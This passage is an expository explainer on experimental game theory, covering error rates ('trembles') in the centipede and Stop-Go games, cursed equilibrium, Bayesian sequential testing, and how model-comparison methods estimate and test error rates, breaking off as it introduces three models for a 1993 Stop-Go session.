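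The program searched for the lowest score with Powell's method, a standard routine for minimising a function of several variables. It repeated the search for all 2,000 combinations of 100 possible upper limits and 20 possible error rates, and El-Gamal and colleagues ran it on Cray supercomputers. They accepted a solution when its score was below 10⁻²⁰. A plan with a score that low is an equilibrium to within a negligible margin, but it may not be the only one.

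### When to stop

El-Gamal and colleagues began by treating the two versions as equally likely, giving odds of 1. After each match, they multiplied the odds by the probability of the results under the sequential version divided by their probability under the non-sequential version. They planned to stop when the odds rose above an upper boundary or fell below a lower one.

The boundaries balance the penalty for running another match against the risk of choosing the wrong version. El-Gamal and colleagues set the penalty at 0.01 for each match and 1 for a wrong choice. These numbers reflect how much they disliked being wrong, not the dollar costs of the sessions. With even starting odds, their formula puts the upper boundary at 100 times the average amount by which one match should raise the logarithm of the odds if the sequential version is true. When the experimenters expect to learn little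 from each match, the boundary is low and they accept weaker evidence.

They could stop only at the end of a session, because each session contained three or four matches.

| After match | Odds in favour of the sequential version |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 6.68 |
| 12 | 1.26 |
| 15 | 2.60 |
| 19 | 4.67 |

After match 19 they stopped and accepted the sequential version. Since they had carried on at 2.60, the upper boundary must have been between 2.60 and 4.67.

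Odds of 4.67 correspond to a probability of 82 per cent, which is weak evidence for rejecting a theory. A single match could also change the odds sharply, as when match 11 cut them from 6.62 to 1.17. The first 12 matches came from an earlier version of the study that used a different model. El-Gamal and colleagues point out that under the new model they would have stopped after eight. They would have reached the same conclusion, but four matches later the evidence for it had almost disappeared.

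The match-by-match results can be checked for learning without the model. Among Reds who passed at move one of their first game, 14 met a Blue who also passed, and all 14 Reds passed again at move one of their second game. Another 12 Reds met a Blue who took, and four of these Reds switched to taking at move one of their second game. One would expect this pattern if Reds were learning about Blues in general.

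The Blues show much less change. Eleven of them passed in their first game and had the chance to pass again in their second. Five had received the $32, and all five passed again. The other six had received only $4 because Red took at move three, but five of them still passed the next time. With numbers this small, it is hard to tell learning from a lasting habit of passing.

### Errors, altruists and pessimism

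In the sequential version, the most probable values were an error rate of 0.15, an altruist share of 20 per cent and a highest upper limit of 25 per cent. The average estimate of the error rate was 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At an error rate of 0.15, about one move in thirteen was visibly wrong.

The estimates imply that students badly underestimated how many altruists there were. If the upper limits are spread evenly between zero and 25 per cent, the average student expected only about 6 per cent of players to be altruists. This may also explain why the altruist share differs so much from the 5 per cent estimated in 1992. Kawagoe and Takizawa describe the 1992 figure as the share that players believed in, which is close to the 6 per cent that students expected here.

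Errors and altruists can account for the passing, but the model needs the students' pessimism to explain why they took so often. At an error rate of 0.15, Blue should pass at move two if he then believes there is more than an 8 per cent chance that Red is an altruist. If everyone had known that the true share of altruists was 20 per cent, selfish players would have intended to pass at both of the first two moves, and players would have taken there only by accident, 7.5 per cent of the time. In the 76 games, Reds took at move one 32 per cent of the time, and Blues took at move two 40 per cent of the time.

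A model with an altruist share of 20 per cent and an error rate of 0.15 fits Red's choices at move three, Red's last move, fairly well. Given how many Reds passed at move one, the model predicts that Red will pass at move three about 30 per cent of the time. Red passed in 11 of the 31 games that reached move three, or 35 per cent.

El-Gamal and colleagues also tried four other assumptions about how the upper limits vary between students. Under three of them, the odds still favoured the sequential version, with values between about 2 and 17. Under the fourth, which spread the limits up to 50 per cent, the odds strongly favoured the non-sequential version, but this assumption fitted the data far worse than the original one. They couldn't test a different shape for each student's own beliefs, because solving the game again would have taken hundreds more hours of supercomputer time.

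## Does it matter whether players allow for each other's mistakes?

In the centipede study, El-Gamal and colleagues assumed that their students knew how often everyone made mistakes and allowed for this when planning. The experimental papers call such players sophisticated. People might instead plan as if nobody made mistakes. They would then intend to play the equilibrium without errors, but would sometimes choose at random.

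The two models are easy to confuse because both use the formula (1 − ε)p + ε/2 to convert p, the probability that a player intends a choice, into the probability of observing that choice. But p changes with ε only if players allow for each other's errors. If they ignore errors, only the experimenter uses ε.

Players who ignore each other's mistakes are generally not in equilibrium, because they are wrong about what the other player does. In Stop-Go, for example, Player 1 may expect Player 2 to choose Left 70 per cent of the time when mistakes have reduced this to 62 per cent.

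### How far apart the predictions are

The figures in this comparison are calculations for Stop-Go with A = 10/3, not experimental results. The first percentage in each cell is for players who allow for errors, and the second is for players who ignore them.

| Prior and error rate | Go in a, observed | Go in b, observed | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π = 0.5, ε = 0.1 | 95%, 95% | 57%, 59% | 50%, 50% |
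| π = 0.9, ε = 0.4 | 20%, 31% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 62% |
| π = 0.1, ε = 0.2 | 90%, 90% | 10%, 15% | 10%, 50% |

At even odds and an error rate of 0.1, the models differ only in how often Player 1 goes in state b, and only by two percentage points. An experimenter would need about 4,800 choices in state b, or about 9,600 games, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap with a test at the 5 per cent level. Even this assumes the choices are independent, whereas most experiments collect several from each person. Doubling the error rate to 0.2 doubles the gap and reduces the number of choices needed to about 1,200.

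At π = 0.9 and ε = 0.4, about 50 replies from Player 2 would be enough. Since he replies only after Go, collecting them would take 140 to 190 games. However, an error rate of 0.4 means one wrong move in five, which is high for people who understand the game.

A low prior makes it easier to tell whether players allow for each other's errors. With π = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, players who allow for errors are in the separating region, where Player 2 intends Right, while players who ignore errors still choose Left half the time. A dozen replies would probably be enough to distinguish the two, and it would take 50 to 70 games to collect them.

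These designs also differ in how much players lose by ignoring errors. Suppose everyone ignores them, the prizes are $10 and $6, and stopping pays $3, as in the 1996 experiment. At π = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, a Player 2 who started to allow for errors would intend Right every time and gain about 6 cents per reply. At π = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the same change would gain him about $1.47 per reply. An experiment at π = 0.5 is therefore a weak test of whether people can allow for errors, because they have almost no incentive to do so.

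### The Vertigo experiment

El-Gamal and Palfrey (1995), in *Vertigo*, tested the two models on laboratory data from a game in which only one side has private information. They needed to include errors because of what they call the zero-likelihood problem. In the Bayes-Nash equilibrium of their game, players never take certain actions, so if anyone takes one even once, the theory gives the whole data set a probability of zero.

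Stop-Go has the same difficulty. Without errors, the theory predicts that Player 1 never stops in state a at even odds, so one such stop in a thousand games would refute it, even if it predicted the other 999 correctly. With an error rate of 0.1, the predicted probability of that stop is 5 per cent, so observing one would not by itself refute the theory.

El-Gamal and Palfrey compared six models. For each of three ways of revising beliefs, there is one model in which players allow for errors when they form their strategies and one in which they don't. They used a Bayesian comparison of how probable each model made the observed choices, taking into account that the experimenters had to estimate the error parameters from the same data.

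Models in which players ignored each other's errors fit the data better than models in which players allowed for them. Players also seemed to learn little from each other's moves. In the 1992 working-paper version, the two best models assumed that players ignored errors and did either no updating or dampened updating. Both had a much higher likelihood than the other four models.

It is less clear how the players' updating compared with Bayes' rule. The working paper describes the three ways of updating as fast, slow and none. The published version of *Vertigo* (1995) lists Bayes' rule, a faster rule and none, and reports that "no (or slower)" updating beat faster updating. Bayes' rule may be the slower rule in that comparison. Both versions count against the idea that people overreact to what they see, but the working paper gives more direct evidence that they react too little.

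Comparing six models also can't show that the best of them is right. El-Gamal and Palfrey noted in their 1996 paper on experimental design that a model with low odds against a few alternatives will have even lower odds against a larger group. Adding a seventh model would therefore leave the sophisticated models rejected, but the seventh might do better than the current best ones.

### When slow updating looks like allowing for errors

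*Vertigo* varied whether players allow for each other's errors and whether they use Bayes' rule, but the two are hard to separate because different combinations can produce the same belief. Suppose that the two states are equally likely, Player 1 intends to go only in state a, and ε is 0.2. If Player 2 allows for errors and uses Bayes' rule, he is 90 per cent sure of state a after seeing Go. If he ignores errors and uses Bayes' rule, he is certain of it. But if he ignores errors and moves his belief only 80 per cent of the way from one half to certainty, he is also 90 per cent sure.

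At even odds, a player who has never thought about mistakes can behave exactly like one who allows for them correctly, if he is slow to change his mind. This holds for any error rate ε, provided the change in his belief falls short by the fraction ε.

The match fails when the prior is lopsided. At π = 0.1, the player who allows for errors is only 50 per cent sure of state a after Go, while the slow updater is 82 per cent sure. The match also fails if Player 1 goes and then stops when given another chance in the same state. For a player who allows for errors, the two moves cancel out and his belief returns to one half. The slow updater's belief falls from 90 per cent to 18 per cent, because he treats the second move as intended and gives the first too little weight.

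This can't fully explain the *Vertigo* result, since the published comparison included players who both allow for errors and use Bayes' rule, and the sophisticated models did worse. But it does mean that testing whether people allow for errors depends on correctly modelling how they update their beliefs, and vice versa.

### Is the error rate common knowledge?

*Vertigo* is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the error rate is common knowledge, because players who ignore errors plan as if they didn't even know the rate themselves.

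The centipede study assumed that players allow for each other's mistakes, and two of its three researchers also wrote *Vertigo*. If the students ignored errors, a selfish Blue would pass at move two only if he thought Red had at least a 14.3 per cent chance of being an altruist, rather than the 8 per cent or so needed if he allowed for errors at the estimated rate of 0.15. That might change the estimates of how common altruists were and how common students thought they were. The conclusion that students were too pessimistic would probably still hold, because if everyone had known that 20 per cent of players were altruists, selfish players would have intended to pass at the first two moves whether or not they allowed for errors.

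Players could also know that mistakes happen without knowing how often. If the true rate in Stop-Go is 0.1 and both players think it is 0.05, the observed frequency of Go in state b at even odds is 58 per cent, halfway between the predictions of the two models. Near a boundary, a misjudgement of that size could matter much more.

Players might learn the true rate from experience, but slowly. At π = 0.9 and ε = 0.4, Player 1 expects Left 70 per cent of the time if she ignores errors, but sees it 62 per cent of the time if Player 2 ignores them too. She would need around 270 replies to have a good chance of detecting the difference statistically, far more than most experiments would give her. She might still notice sooner that going gives her a higher payoff than she expected.

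In Stop-Go, assuming common knowledge is therefore convenient and does little harm when priors are moderate and error rates are low. At extreme priors, this assumption produces the separating equilibria, so anyone who predicts them is relying on players to allow for each other's mistakes, which the *Vertigo* players apparently didn't do.

### Cursed equilibrium

An equilibrium model can assume that people learn too little from each other's moves. In *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005), players correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. When an item is worth the same to every bidder but its value is uncertain, the winner is often someone who overestimated it. Bidders who don't consider what the others' lower bids reveal tend to pay too much.

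A number χ (chi) between 0 and 1 measures how cursed a player is. The player gives probability χ to the idea that others act in the same way whatever they know, and probability 1 − χ to their true strategy. Eyster and Rabin show that the belief after seeing a move is then

χ × (prior belief) + (1 − χ) × (belief from Bayes' rule).

When χ = 0, the player updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, and when χ = 1, the player learns nothing. If a bicycle buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 and Bayes' rule would raise it to 0.8 when the seller rides up, a χ of 0.5 raises it only to 0.65.

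Eyster and Rabin illustrate the idea with a used car priced at $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a peach, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The buyer and seller decide simultaneously whether to trade. The seller knows which type the car is and will sell only a lemon. A buyer with cursedness χ thinks a car he buys has a χ/2 chance of being a peach, so he values it at 1,500χ dollars. If χ is above 2/3, he agrees to buy, and every car he gets is a lemon.

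A fully rational buyer could correctly make the same calculation for a different reason. If sellers choose at random with probability ε, they sell a peach by mistake with probability ε/2, and the car is worth 1,500ε dollars on average to anyone who buys it.

Cursed players are also less likely than players who ignore errors to discover that they are wrong. A player who ignores errors has false expectations about how often others take each action, and can eventually discover this by counting those actions. A cursed player has correct expectations about these frequencies, so only a record of what other players knew when they moved would reveal the mistake.

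Across the experiments that Eyster and Rabin analysed, every degree of cursedness (χ) between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than Bayes-Nash equilibrium, except in one condition of one experiment. This is good evidence that people neglect information, but the range is too wide to show how much they neglect.

In one experiment, people could stay silent about what they knew. Fully rational listeners should assume the worst about anyone who says nothing, so in equilibrium everyone speaks. Cursed listeners are less suspicious, so people with moderately bad news can keep quiet, and the data supported this prediction.

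Results from experimental juries were more mixed, with votes directly supporting cursed equilibrium in large juries but not in small ones. However, once Eyster and Rabin controlled for how much each error reduced a participant's payoff, errors in the direction of cursedness were more common than errors in the opposite direction. Uniform trembles would not favor either direction, so this is evidence that some mistakes come from misreading other people and not just from random slips.

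Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that their concept makes unrealistic predictions in some games, isn't well defined in others, and can give different answers for different descriptions of the same game. It also coincides with Bayes-Nash equilibrium whenever no player's payoff depends on another's private information. It therefore doesn't change the prediction in reputation games such as the centipede, where Blue cares about Red's type only because it helps him predict her next move.

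### Cursed players in games with turns

In Eyster and Rabin's model, players choose a complete plan at the start. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) instead applies cursedness at each stage. Players revise their beliefs after every move, but only a fraction 1 − χ of the way to the Bayesian belief, so a belief never falls below χ times its previous value, even after a move that has zero probability in equilibrium.

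This restricts the beliefs that a theorist can use to support an equilibrium. In the beer-quiche game, both pooling equilibria need the bully's belief that the stranger is strong to fall from 90 per cent to one half or less after an unexpected breakfast. A cursed bully always puts the probability at 0.9χ or higher. If χ is above 5/9, that is more than one half, and both pooling equilibria fail. The strong then order beer, the weak order quiche, and the bully spares them all, because even after seeing quiche he thinks the stranger is probably strong. A uniform tremble with ε above 0.2 also leads the strong to intend beer and the weak to intend quiche, but there quiche is safe for the weak because strong strangers sometimes order it by accident.

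Fong and colleagues tested the theory on two signalling games from a 1993 experiment by Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt. The sender has one of two equally likely types and sends message I or S, and the receiver replies with C, D or E. Both games have one equilibrium in which every sender chooses I and another in which every sender chooses S, and the intuitive criterion selects the first in each game. Standard theory therefore gives no reason for people to play the two games differently.

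Brandts and Holt suggested that some receivers are naive, meaning that they still think the types are equally likely after seeing the message. Such a receiver always replies with C. The table gives the sender's payoff from each message against a naive receiver, and how often senders chose I in the later rounds.

| Sender | Game | Payoff from I | Payoff from S | Chose I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Game 3 | 45 | 30 | 97% |
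| Type 1 | Game 4 | 30 | 45 | 0% |
| Type 2 | Game 3 | 30 | 45 | 46% |
| Type 2 | Game 4 | 30 | 45 | 44% |

Type 1 senders behaved almost exactly as they should when facing naive receivers. Type 2 senders chose S only about half the time, although it should have been better for them in both games. Cursedness explains why their behaviour was nearly the same in the two games, but not why so many of them chose I.

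The separating pattern in Game 3 is an equilibrium only if χ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. This threshold is just inside the range of values that outperform Bayes-Nash equilibrium in Eyster and Rabin's comparison, so receivers would have to be quite strongly cursed.

In Stop-Go, cursedness changes behaviour much more than ignoring errors does. At π = 0.5, Player 2's belief after Go has to reach 0.625 before he is willing to choose Left. If he updates only half as far as he should, Bayes' rule has to point to 0.75, and Player 1 has to make Go a stronger sign of state a by going less often in state b. With ε = 0.1, the calculations give these observed frequencies of Go in b:

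| | Players allow for errors | Players ignore errors |
|---|---|---|
| χ = 0 | 57% | 59% |
| χ = 0.5 | 32% | 35% |

Player 2's behaviour wouldn't reveal the difference, because he chooses Left half the time in all four cases. When players allow for errors, he keeps doing so until χ reaches about 0.72. Beyond that, he intends Right even if Player 1 never intends to go in state b, as he would if he didn't update at all.

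Cursedness can make predictions worse. In the three-move centipede game with one altruist in twenty and no errors, 35 per cent of Reds pass at the first move if Blue uses Bayes' rule. If Blue is half cursed, a pass is weaker evidence to him that Red is an altruist, so fewer selfish Reds can profitably imitate altruists, and the figure falls to 21 per cent. People in centipede experiments usually pass more often than that at the start, so cursedness on its own moves the prediction in the wrong direction.

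*Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), by Shani Cohen and Shengwu Li, models a different mistake, in which players draw the right conclusions from moves they have seen but neglect how moves they haven't seen depend on what happened earlier. *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2023), by Fong, Lin and Palfrey, explains how the two theories differ.

In a signalling game, the two theories can differ on which player is confused. One example in the *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* working paper has an equilibrium in which every sender chooses message A and earns 2. A sender who chose B would earn 1, because the receiver would reply differently. She would earn 4 if the reply were the same as to A. In Cohen and Li's theory, the sender may overlook this change in reply. If she thinks the chance of getting the same reply is more than one in three, she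 prefers B and the equilibrium no longer holds. In the theory of Fong and colleagues, the sender predicts the reply correctly, because the receiver has no private information for her to neglect.

Cohen and Li's theory fits experiments in which people reason better about an event they have seen than about one they have to imagine. In Stop-Go, Player 2 sees Go before he replies, so the theory predicts that he will interpret it correctly and that both players will follow the standard equilibrium. An experimenter could test this by asking some participants to commit to Left or Right before learning whether Player 1 has gone. Cohen and Li's theory predicts that only those participants will neglect what Go reveals about the state, while Fong and colleagues' theory predicts that seeing the move first won't help.

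## How is the error rate estimated from observed choices?

El-Gamal and colleagues saw two ways to avoid the zero-likelihood problem, in which one forbidden choice refutes a theory. Experimenters can discard the forbidden choices, as Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt did in a 1988 study of reputation, or use a model that allows every choice. El-Gamal and colleagues thought discarding data was too ad hoc. It also overstates how well the theory fits. If participants follow the theory in 94 choices out of 100 and the experimenter drops the other six, the fit looks perfect. With an error rate in the model, the experimenter can keep those six choices and use them to estimate the rate.

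The maximum likelihood estimate of ε is the value that makes the whole set of observed choices most probable under the model. That probability is called the likelihood. Because errors are independent, it is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each observed choice. The estimates in the worked examples that follow are calculated from invented data.

### When the theory predicts one action

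Suppose a theory predicts the same action in all n choices, and m of the choices depart from it. Each departure has probability ε/2 and each of the others has probability 1 − ε/2, so the likelihood is

(ε/2)^m × (1 − ε/2)^(n − m).

This is largest when ε/2 equals m/n, so the estimate of ε is 2m/n. Six departures in 100 choices give 0.12.

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies between samples, is 2 × √(0.06 × 0.94/100), or about 0.05. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the data are compatible with error rates from about 0.05 to 0.24. Measuring a true rate of 0.1 to within 0.02 would take around 1,900 choices.

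If no choices depart from the theory, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, but the true error rate may still be positive. A player with an error rate of 0.06 would make 100 choices without a visible mistake about one time in 20. If more than half the choices depart from the theory, the estimate is 1, its maximum, and random guessing would have predicted the choices better than the theory did.

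The calculation does not distinguish mistakes from deliberate departures. If one person in ten always takes the other action on purpose and nobody errs, the estimated error rate is 0.2.

One check that needs no theory is to ask people the same question twice. If they intend the same answer both times, the share of answers that change, s, is 2 × (ε/2) × (1 − ε/2), which gives

ε = 1 − √(1 − 2s).

In experiments that repeat choices between gambles, people commonly change 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. If every change came from a coin flip, ε would be between 0.16 and 0.37. That is probably too high, because some people will have been close to indifferent between the gambles. This method also fails when an equilibrium requires players to mix, since they may then change their answers on purpose.

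### When the equilibrium is mixed

In Stop-Go with A = 10/3 and π = 0.5, Player 1 goes with observed probability 1 − ε/2 in state a and 0.6(1 − ε/2) in state b. Suppose she goes in 95 of 100 games in state a and 57 of 100 in state b. The predicted frequencies match these exactly when the error rate ε is 0.10, so the estimate is 0.10.

Nearly all the precision in the estimate of ε comes from state a, where she intends to go every time. Those 100 games alone give a standard error of 0.044, and adding the games in state b lowers it only to 0.042. The games in state b alone would give a standard error of 0.17, because raising ε by 0.1 changes the predicted number of Go moves there by only three in 100, while chance typically changes the observed number by about five.

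The games in state b are a better test of the theory. Suppose she had chosen Go in 45 of them instead of 57. Those choices alone would give an estimated error rate of 0.5, but the five Stop moves in state a rule out a rate that high. The best estimate for both states together is 0.13, which still predicts 56 Go moves in state b. The error rate can't explain the gap between 45 and 56, so the gap is evidence against the equilibrium.

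Player 2's choices don't help to estimate the error rate ε. At even odds he chooses Left half the time at every error rate up to 0.75, so any sequence of n replies has probability (1/2)^n throughout that range. Statisticians would say that the replies do not identify ε, because different values of it lead to the same predictions. The same is true at π = 0.9 for error rates up to 0.31, where his frequency of Left also depends only on Player 1's payoffs. To measure errors, an experimenter needs choices in which players strictly prefer one action.

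Near a boundary, the analyst can draw too strong a conclusion from the replies. At π = 0.1, Player 2 intends Left half the time if ε is below 0.125 and never if it is above. If he chooses Left in five of 50 replies, the likelihood of those replies increases by a factor of nearly 60 million as ε rises past 0.125. The estimate will then almost certainly be above 0.125, however careful the players are, because nothing else in the model can explain why Player 2 chooses Right so often. This inference depends on the assumption that he knows the error rate and allows for it.

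Jumps like this can also make a computer routine miss the highest likelihood if it searches by moving uphill in small steps. Checking a grid of ε values avoids this problem. Balietti and colleagues used 34 values between 0 and 1.

The estimate is weak evidence about whether players allow for each other's errors. If Player 1 ignored them, she would go with observed probability 0.6 − 0.1ε in state b, and the original data (95 and 57) would still give an estimate of 0.10. These data favour the model in which players allow for errors by odds of only 1.09 to 1.

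### Other things that look like errors

Error rates may fall as people get used to a game. A common way to model this is

ε_t = ε₀e^(−αt),

where ε₀ is the rate in the first round, t counts the rounds played since, and α sets how fast errors fade. With ε₀ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the rate is 0.20 in the first round, 0.12 in the second and 0.07 in the third. A short experiment can barely measure α. In one session of Stop-Go with five pairs and three rounds, Player 1 faces state a seven or eight times, and at an error rate of 0.1 she makes a visible mistake there less than once in two sessions.

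If Player 1 chooses Go more often in later rounds, she may be making fewer errors, or she may have learned that Player 2 guesses badly. The equilibrium can help distinguish these explanations because one error rate governs every choice. If ε falls from 0.2 to 0.05, Go should rise from 90 to 97.5 per cent in state a and from 54 to 58.5 per cent in state b, while Left should stay at 50 per cent. A change in state b alone would suggest that she has changed her strategy.

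*A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (2002) analysed two samples of 46 people who each made 90 choices between pairs of gambles. In the best-fitting model, people's tastes varied from one choice to the next and they also trembled. With experience, they trembled less and their choices came closer to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. A model with trembles alone would have counted part of the shift towards expected utility theory as a fall in errors.

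Balietti and colleagues also assumed that players may misjudge the prior, acting on a perceived value of π that is off by up to δ in either direction. They considered values of δ up to 0.2. This assumption is hard to take literally at even odds, since their instructions told participants that the two states were equally likely. It works better as a statistical device that stops the theory from failing because its predictions are slightly too exact.

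Letting players misjudge π gives the theory a lot of freedom, though. Without errors, and with A = 10/3, Player 1 goes in state b 40 per cent of the time if both players think π is 0.4, and 90 per cent of the time if they think it is 0.6. Allowing misjudgements of 0.2 widens the range to between 26 and 100 per cent, so almost any result in state b would fit. The theory can explain the 57 Go moves in the example without errors if players put π at 0.487. Only the five stops in state a show that an error rate is needed, because players who misjudged π by enough to stop there on purpose would always go in state b.

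People also differ in how careful they are. If everyone errs at a rate of 0.12, an average of six choices in 100 are visibly wrong. The average is the same if 12 per cent of people always choose at random and the rest never err. But with ten people making ten choices each, the standard error of the estimated error rate is about 0.11 in the second case instead of 0.05, because the estimate depends heavily on how many random choosers are in the sample. Treating all 100 choices as independent in that case would make the estimate look about twice as precise as it is.

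Repeated choices by the same person help to separate errors from lasting differences between people. In their centipede study, El-Gamal and colleagues calculated the joint probability of all of a player's moves, first assuming the player was selfish and then assuming the player was an altruist, and weighted the two results by the share of altruists. If that share is 20 per cent and ε is 0.15, then, judging only by Red's last moves, a Red who passes at move three is about three times as likely to be an altruist as a selfish player who made an error. If she passes there in both of her games, she is 38 times as likely to be an altruist as a selfish player.

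### Averaging over the unknown rate

Bayesian estimation starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of ε is before anyone has seen the data, and then uses the data to update it by Bayes' rule. El-Gamal and colleagues started by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and did the same for the other two unknown numbers in their model.

With that prior, six departures in 100 choices make 0.12 the most probable error rate, the same as the maximum likelihood estimate. The average of the posterior distribution is slightly higher, at 0.14, because the distribution extends further above 0.12 than below it. The prior matters more in small samples. Ten choices without a departure give a maximum likelihood estimate of zero but a Bayesian average of 0.17. This is more sensible than zero, though much of it comes from assuming beforehand that error rates of 0.5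 and 0.9 were perfectly plausible.

To compare two theories, a Bayesian averages each theory's likelihood over the prior on the error rate and takes the ratio of the averages. Each average depends on how wide the prior is. For the six departures in 100, the average likelihood is 12 per cent of the maximum if the prior covers all rates from 0 to 1, and 40 per cent if it covers only rates from 0 to 0.3. The narrower prior makes the same theory look more than three times as good on the same data, because it puts less weight on error rates that fit badly.

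If two theories share a prior and fit best at similar error rates, this effect largely cancels. El-Gamal and colleagues reported that the data dominated the prior and that any reasonable prior would have led to the same choice between their two models. This is plausible because the average error rate was 0.17 under both models. The problem is more serious when only one theory has an extra parameter, such as α or δ, because the width of the prior on that parameter then affects only one side of the comparison.

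A wide prior also matters when choosing a design, since there are no data yet to correct it. Balietti and colleagues simulated participants by drawing each parameter at random from its full range. In half of these simulations ε starts above 0.5, so more than one choice in four is wrong wherever a player has a single intended action. Designs that look informative for such players may not be best for careful ones. Balietti and colleagues note that experimenters who know more about the parameters can draw them unevenly instead.

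### Is there a tremble at all?

If a theory predicts one action with certainty and the rest of the theory is right, a single departure from that action proves that ε is above zero. Showing this is harder when the model already has another source of noise. For example, a person may pick the worse of two gambles because they are hard to compare, and an analyst may want to know whether that person also sometimes chooses without looking at the gambles.

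*Testing for the presence of a tremble in economic experiments* (Moffatt and Peters, 2001) uses the three classical hypothesis tests to check whether ε is zero in choices between two options. It also extends the method to data with many choices from each person, taken from a well-known experiment. The likelihood ratio test compares the best fit with trembles to the best fit without them. The Wald test compares the estimate of ε with its standard error. The score test measures how steeply the likelihood rises as ε moves away from zero, so it requires fitting only the model without trembles.

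The likelihood ratio test for trembles needs care because the error rate, ε, can't be negative. If there are no trembles, then in about half of large samples, mistakes will by chance be slightly rarer than the model without trembles predicts. The best estimate of ε would then be below zero if that were allowed, so it stops at zero and adding trembles doesn't improve the fit. The usual 5 per cent critical value of 3.84 doesn't account for this, so it gives false positives only 2.5 per cent of the time and makes real trembles harder to detect. The correct value in large samples is 2.71.

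Even that correction can be inaccurate in samples of the size experimenters collect. Suppose a model without trembles correctly predicts that people pick the worse gamble 2 per cent of the time. In 50 choices they will make one such mistake on average. The estimate of ε is zero whenever they make one or none, which happens 74 per cent of the time instead of the 50 per cent the correction assumes. With 500 choices, the estimate is still zero 58 per cent of the time. Simulating the test on data without trembles is a safer way to find the critical value.

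Statisticians are still working on how to test hypotheses when parameters lie on the edge of their permitted range. *Mixed LR-C(α)-type tests for irregular hypotheses* (2025) points out that the C(α) test, a relative of the score test, remains usable in this case.

### Using one error rate to compare theories

Work on choices between gambles made the constant error rate a general tool for comparing theories. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, objected that researchers usually judged a theory by counting the responses that fit it and ignored any pattern in the rest. They developed a maximum likelihood method that uses all the responses, and applied it to 23 data sets with several thousand choices. They found no single best theory and ended with four, ranging from simple to flexible, in which each step toward flexibility gave the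 largest improvement in fit for the simplicity lost.

They also suggested using the method to test refinements of Nash equilibrium, the rules game theorists use to discard implausible equilibria. Harless and Camerer (1995) did this in *An error rate analysis of experimental data testing Nash refinements* and reversed the conclusions that earlier researchers had reached by counting consistent responses.

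Allowing for mistakes can reverse which theory the data favour. Suppose 100 people each make three choices between A and B. One theory predicts AAA and another predicts AAB. In the data, 45 people choose AAA, 40 choose AAB and 15 choose ABB. Counting exact matches favours the first theory by 45 to 40. But the 15 people who chose ABB are two mistakes away from AAA and only one away from AAB. In total, 70 of the 300 choices are mistakes under the first theory and 60 are mistakes under the second. With a constant error rate, the data favour the second theory by nearly 400,000 to 1.

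However, those odds would be a poor reason to believe the second theory. Of the 60 choices it counts as mistakes, none are at the first choice, 15 are at the second and 45 are at the third, whereas a constant error rate predicts about 20 at each. AAB has the higher likelihood, but an analyst who reported only the odds and the estimated error rate would miss that neither theory describes these people.

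### How often does the right model win?

In *Model Selection Accuracy in Behavioral Game Theory*, Healy and Park (2022) used each of seven models of how people play games to generate choices for 3,000 simulated participants in 12 games with three actions per player. They then checked, for each participant, whether standard model comparison methods would pick the model that had generated the choices.

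The exercise often failed when all seven models were compared. Six of them assume that people reason a limited number of steps ahead, and their predictions were so similar that several often fitted equally well. Healy and Park got much better results when they compared only two models with clearly different predictions, but even then the wrong model sometimes fitted best for a substantial fraction of participants.

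One cause was another form of the zero-likelihood problem. In cross-validation, an analyst fits a model to some of the choices and scores it on how well it predicts the rest. If the choices used for fitting contain no mistakes, the estimated error rate is zero, and a single mistake among the remaining choices gives the model a likelihood of zero. Healy and Park call this an infinite penalty, and it can eliminate the true model.

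The true model can fail fairly often when the analyst leaves out one choice at a time. Suppose a participant with an error rate of 0.1 makes 12 choices between two actions. The probability of exactly one visible mistake is 34 per cent. When the analyst leaves that choice out, the other 11 contain no mistakes, so the estimated error rate is zero and the model rules out the mistake that was left out. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior would avoid this, because after 11 choices without a mistake they would still put the probability of a mistake on the next one at about 8 per cent.

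The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria also avoid it. They fit each model to all the data and subtract a penalty for every parameter. Healy and Park found them more reliable than cross-validation in most of their tests, but the penalties are rigid. When players had many more actions to choose from, which should have made the models easier to tell apart, the criteria did worse for two of the models. Healy and Park therefore advise researchers to simulate their own comparison before applying it to real data.

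Earlier simulations had shown similar problems. Healy and Park describe a 2001 study by Timothy Salmon in which learning models that should not have fitted the data often passed the test.

Healy and Park got more accurate results from games designed to separate their models. *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types*, a later version of the study by Balietti and colleagues, found that a design chosen by their procedure needed significantly less data to distinguish models than one suggested by experts.

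An analyst can follow Healy and Park's advice for Stop-Go without a computer. Suppose the analyst already knows the error rate and wants to know whether players allow for each other's errors, and picks whichever model gives the data the higher likelihood. At π = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the analyst would pick the right model between 54 and 62 per cent of the time with 100 games in state b, depending on which model is true, and about 75 per cent of the time with 1,000 games.

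## What happened when people played the Stop-Go game?

Experimenters have played Stop-Go far fewer times than those calculations require. El-Gamal and Palfrey ran one session at Caltech in June 1993, in which ten participants played three rounds in pairs, for a total of 15 matches. The two states were equally likely and A was 3.33. Player 2 had to choose Left or Right even if Player 1 stopped, so every match produced one decision from each player.

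### The three models

El-Gamal and Palfrey compared three models of what players intend to do. Each adds a uniform tremble that can shrink from round to round, and each allows for players misjudging the prior.

In the first model, players intend to play the Bayes-Nash equilibrium and allow for errors. In the second, Player 2 doesn't revise his belief after seeing Go, and Player 1 knows this. When the two states are equally likely, he always guesses state b, where his prize is larger, so Player 1 chooses Go in state a and Stop in state b.

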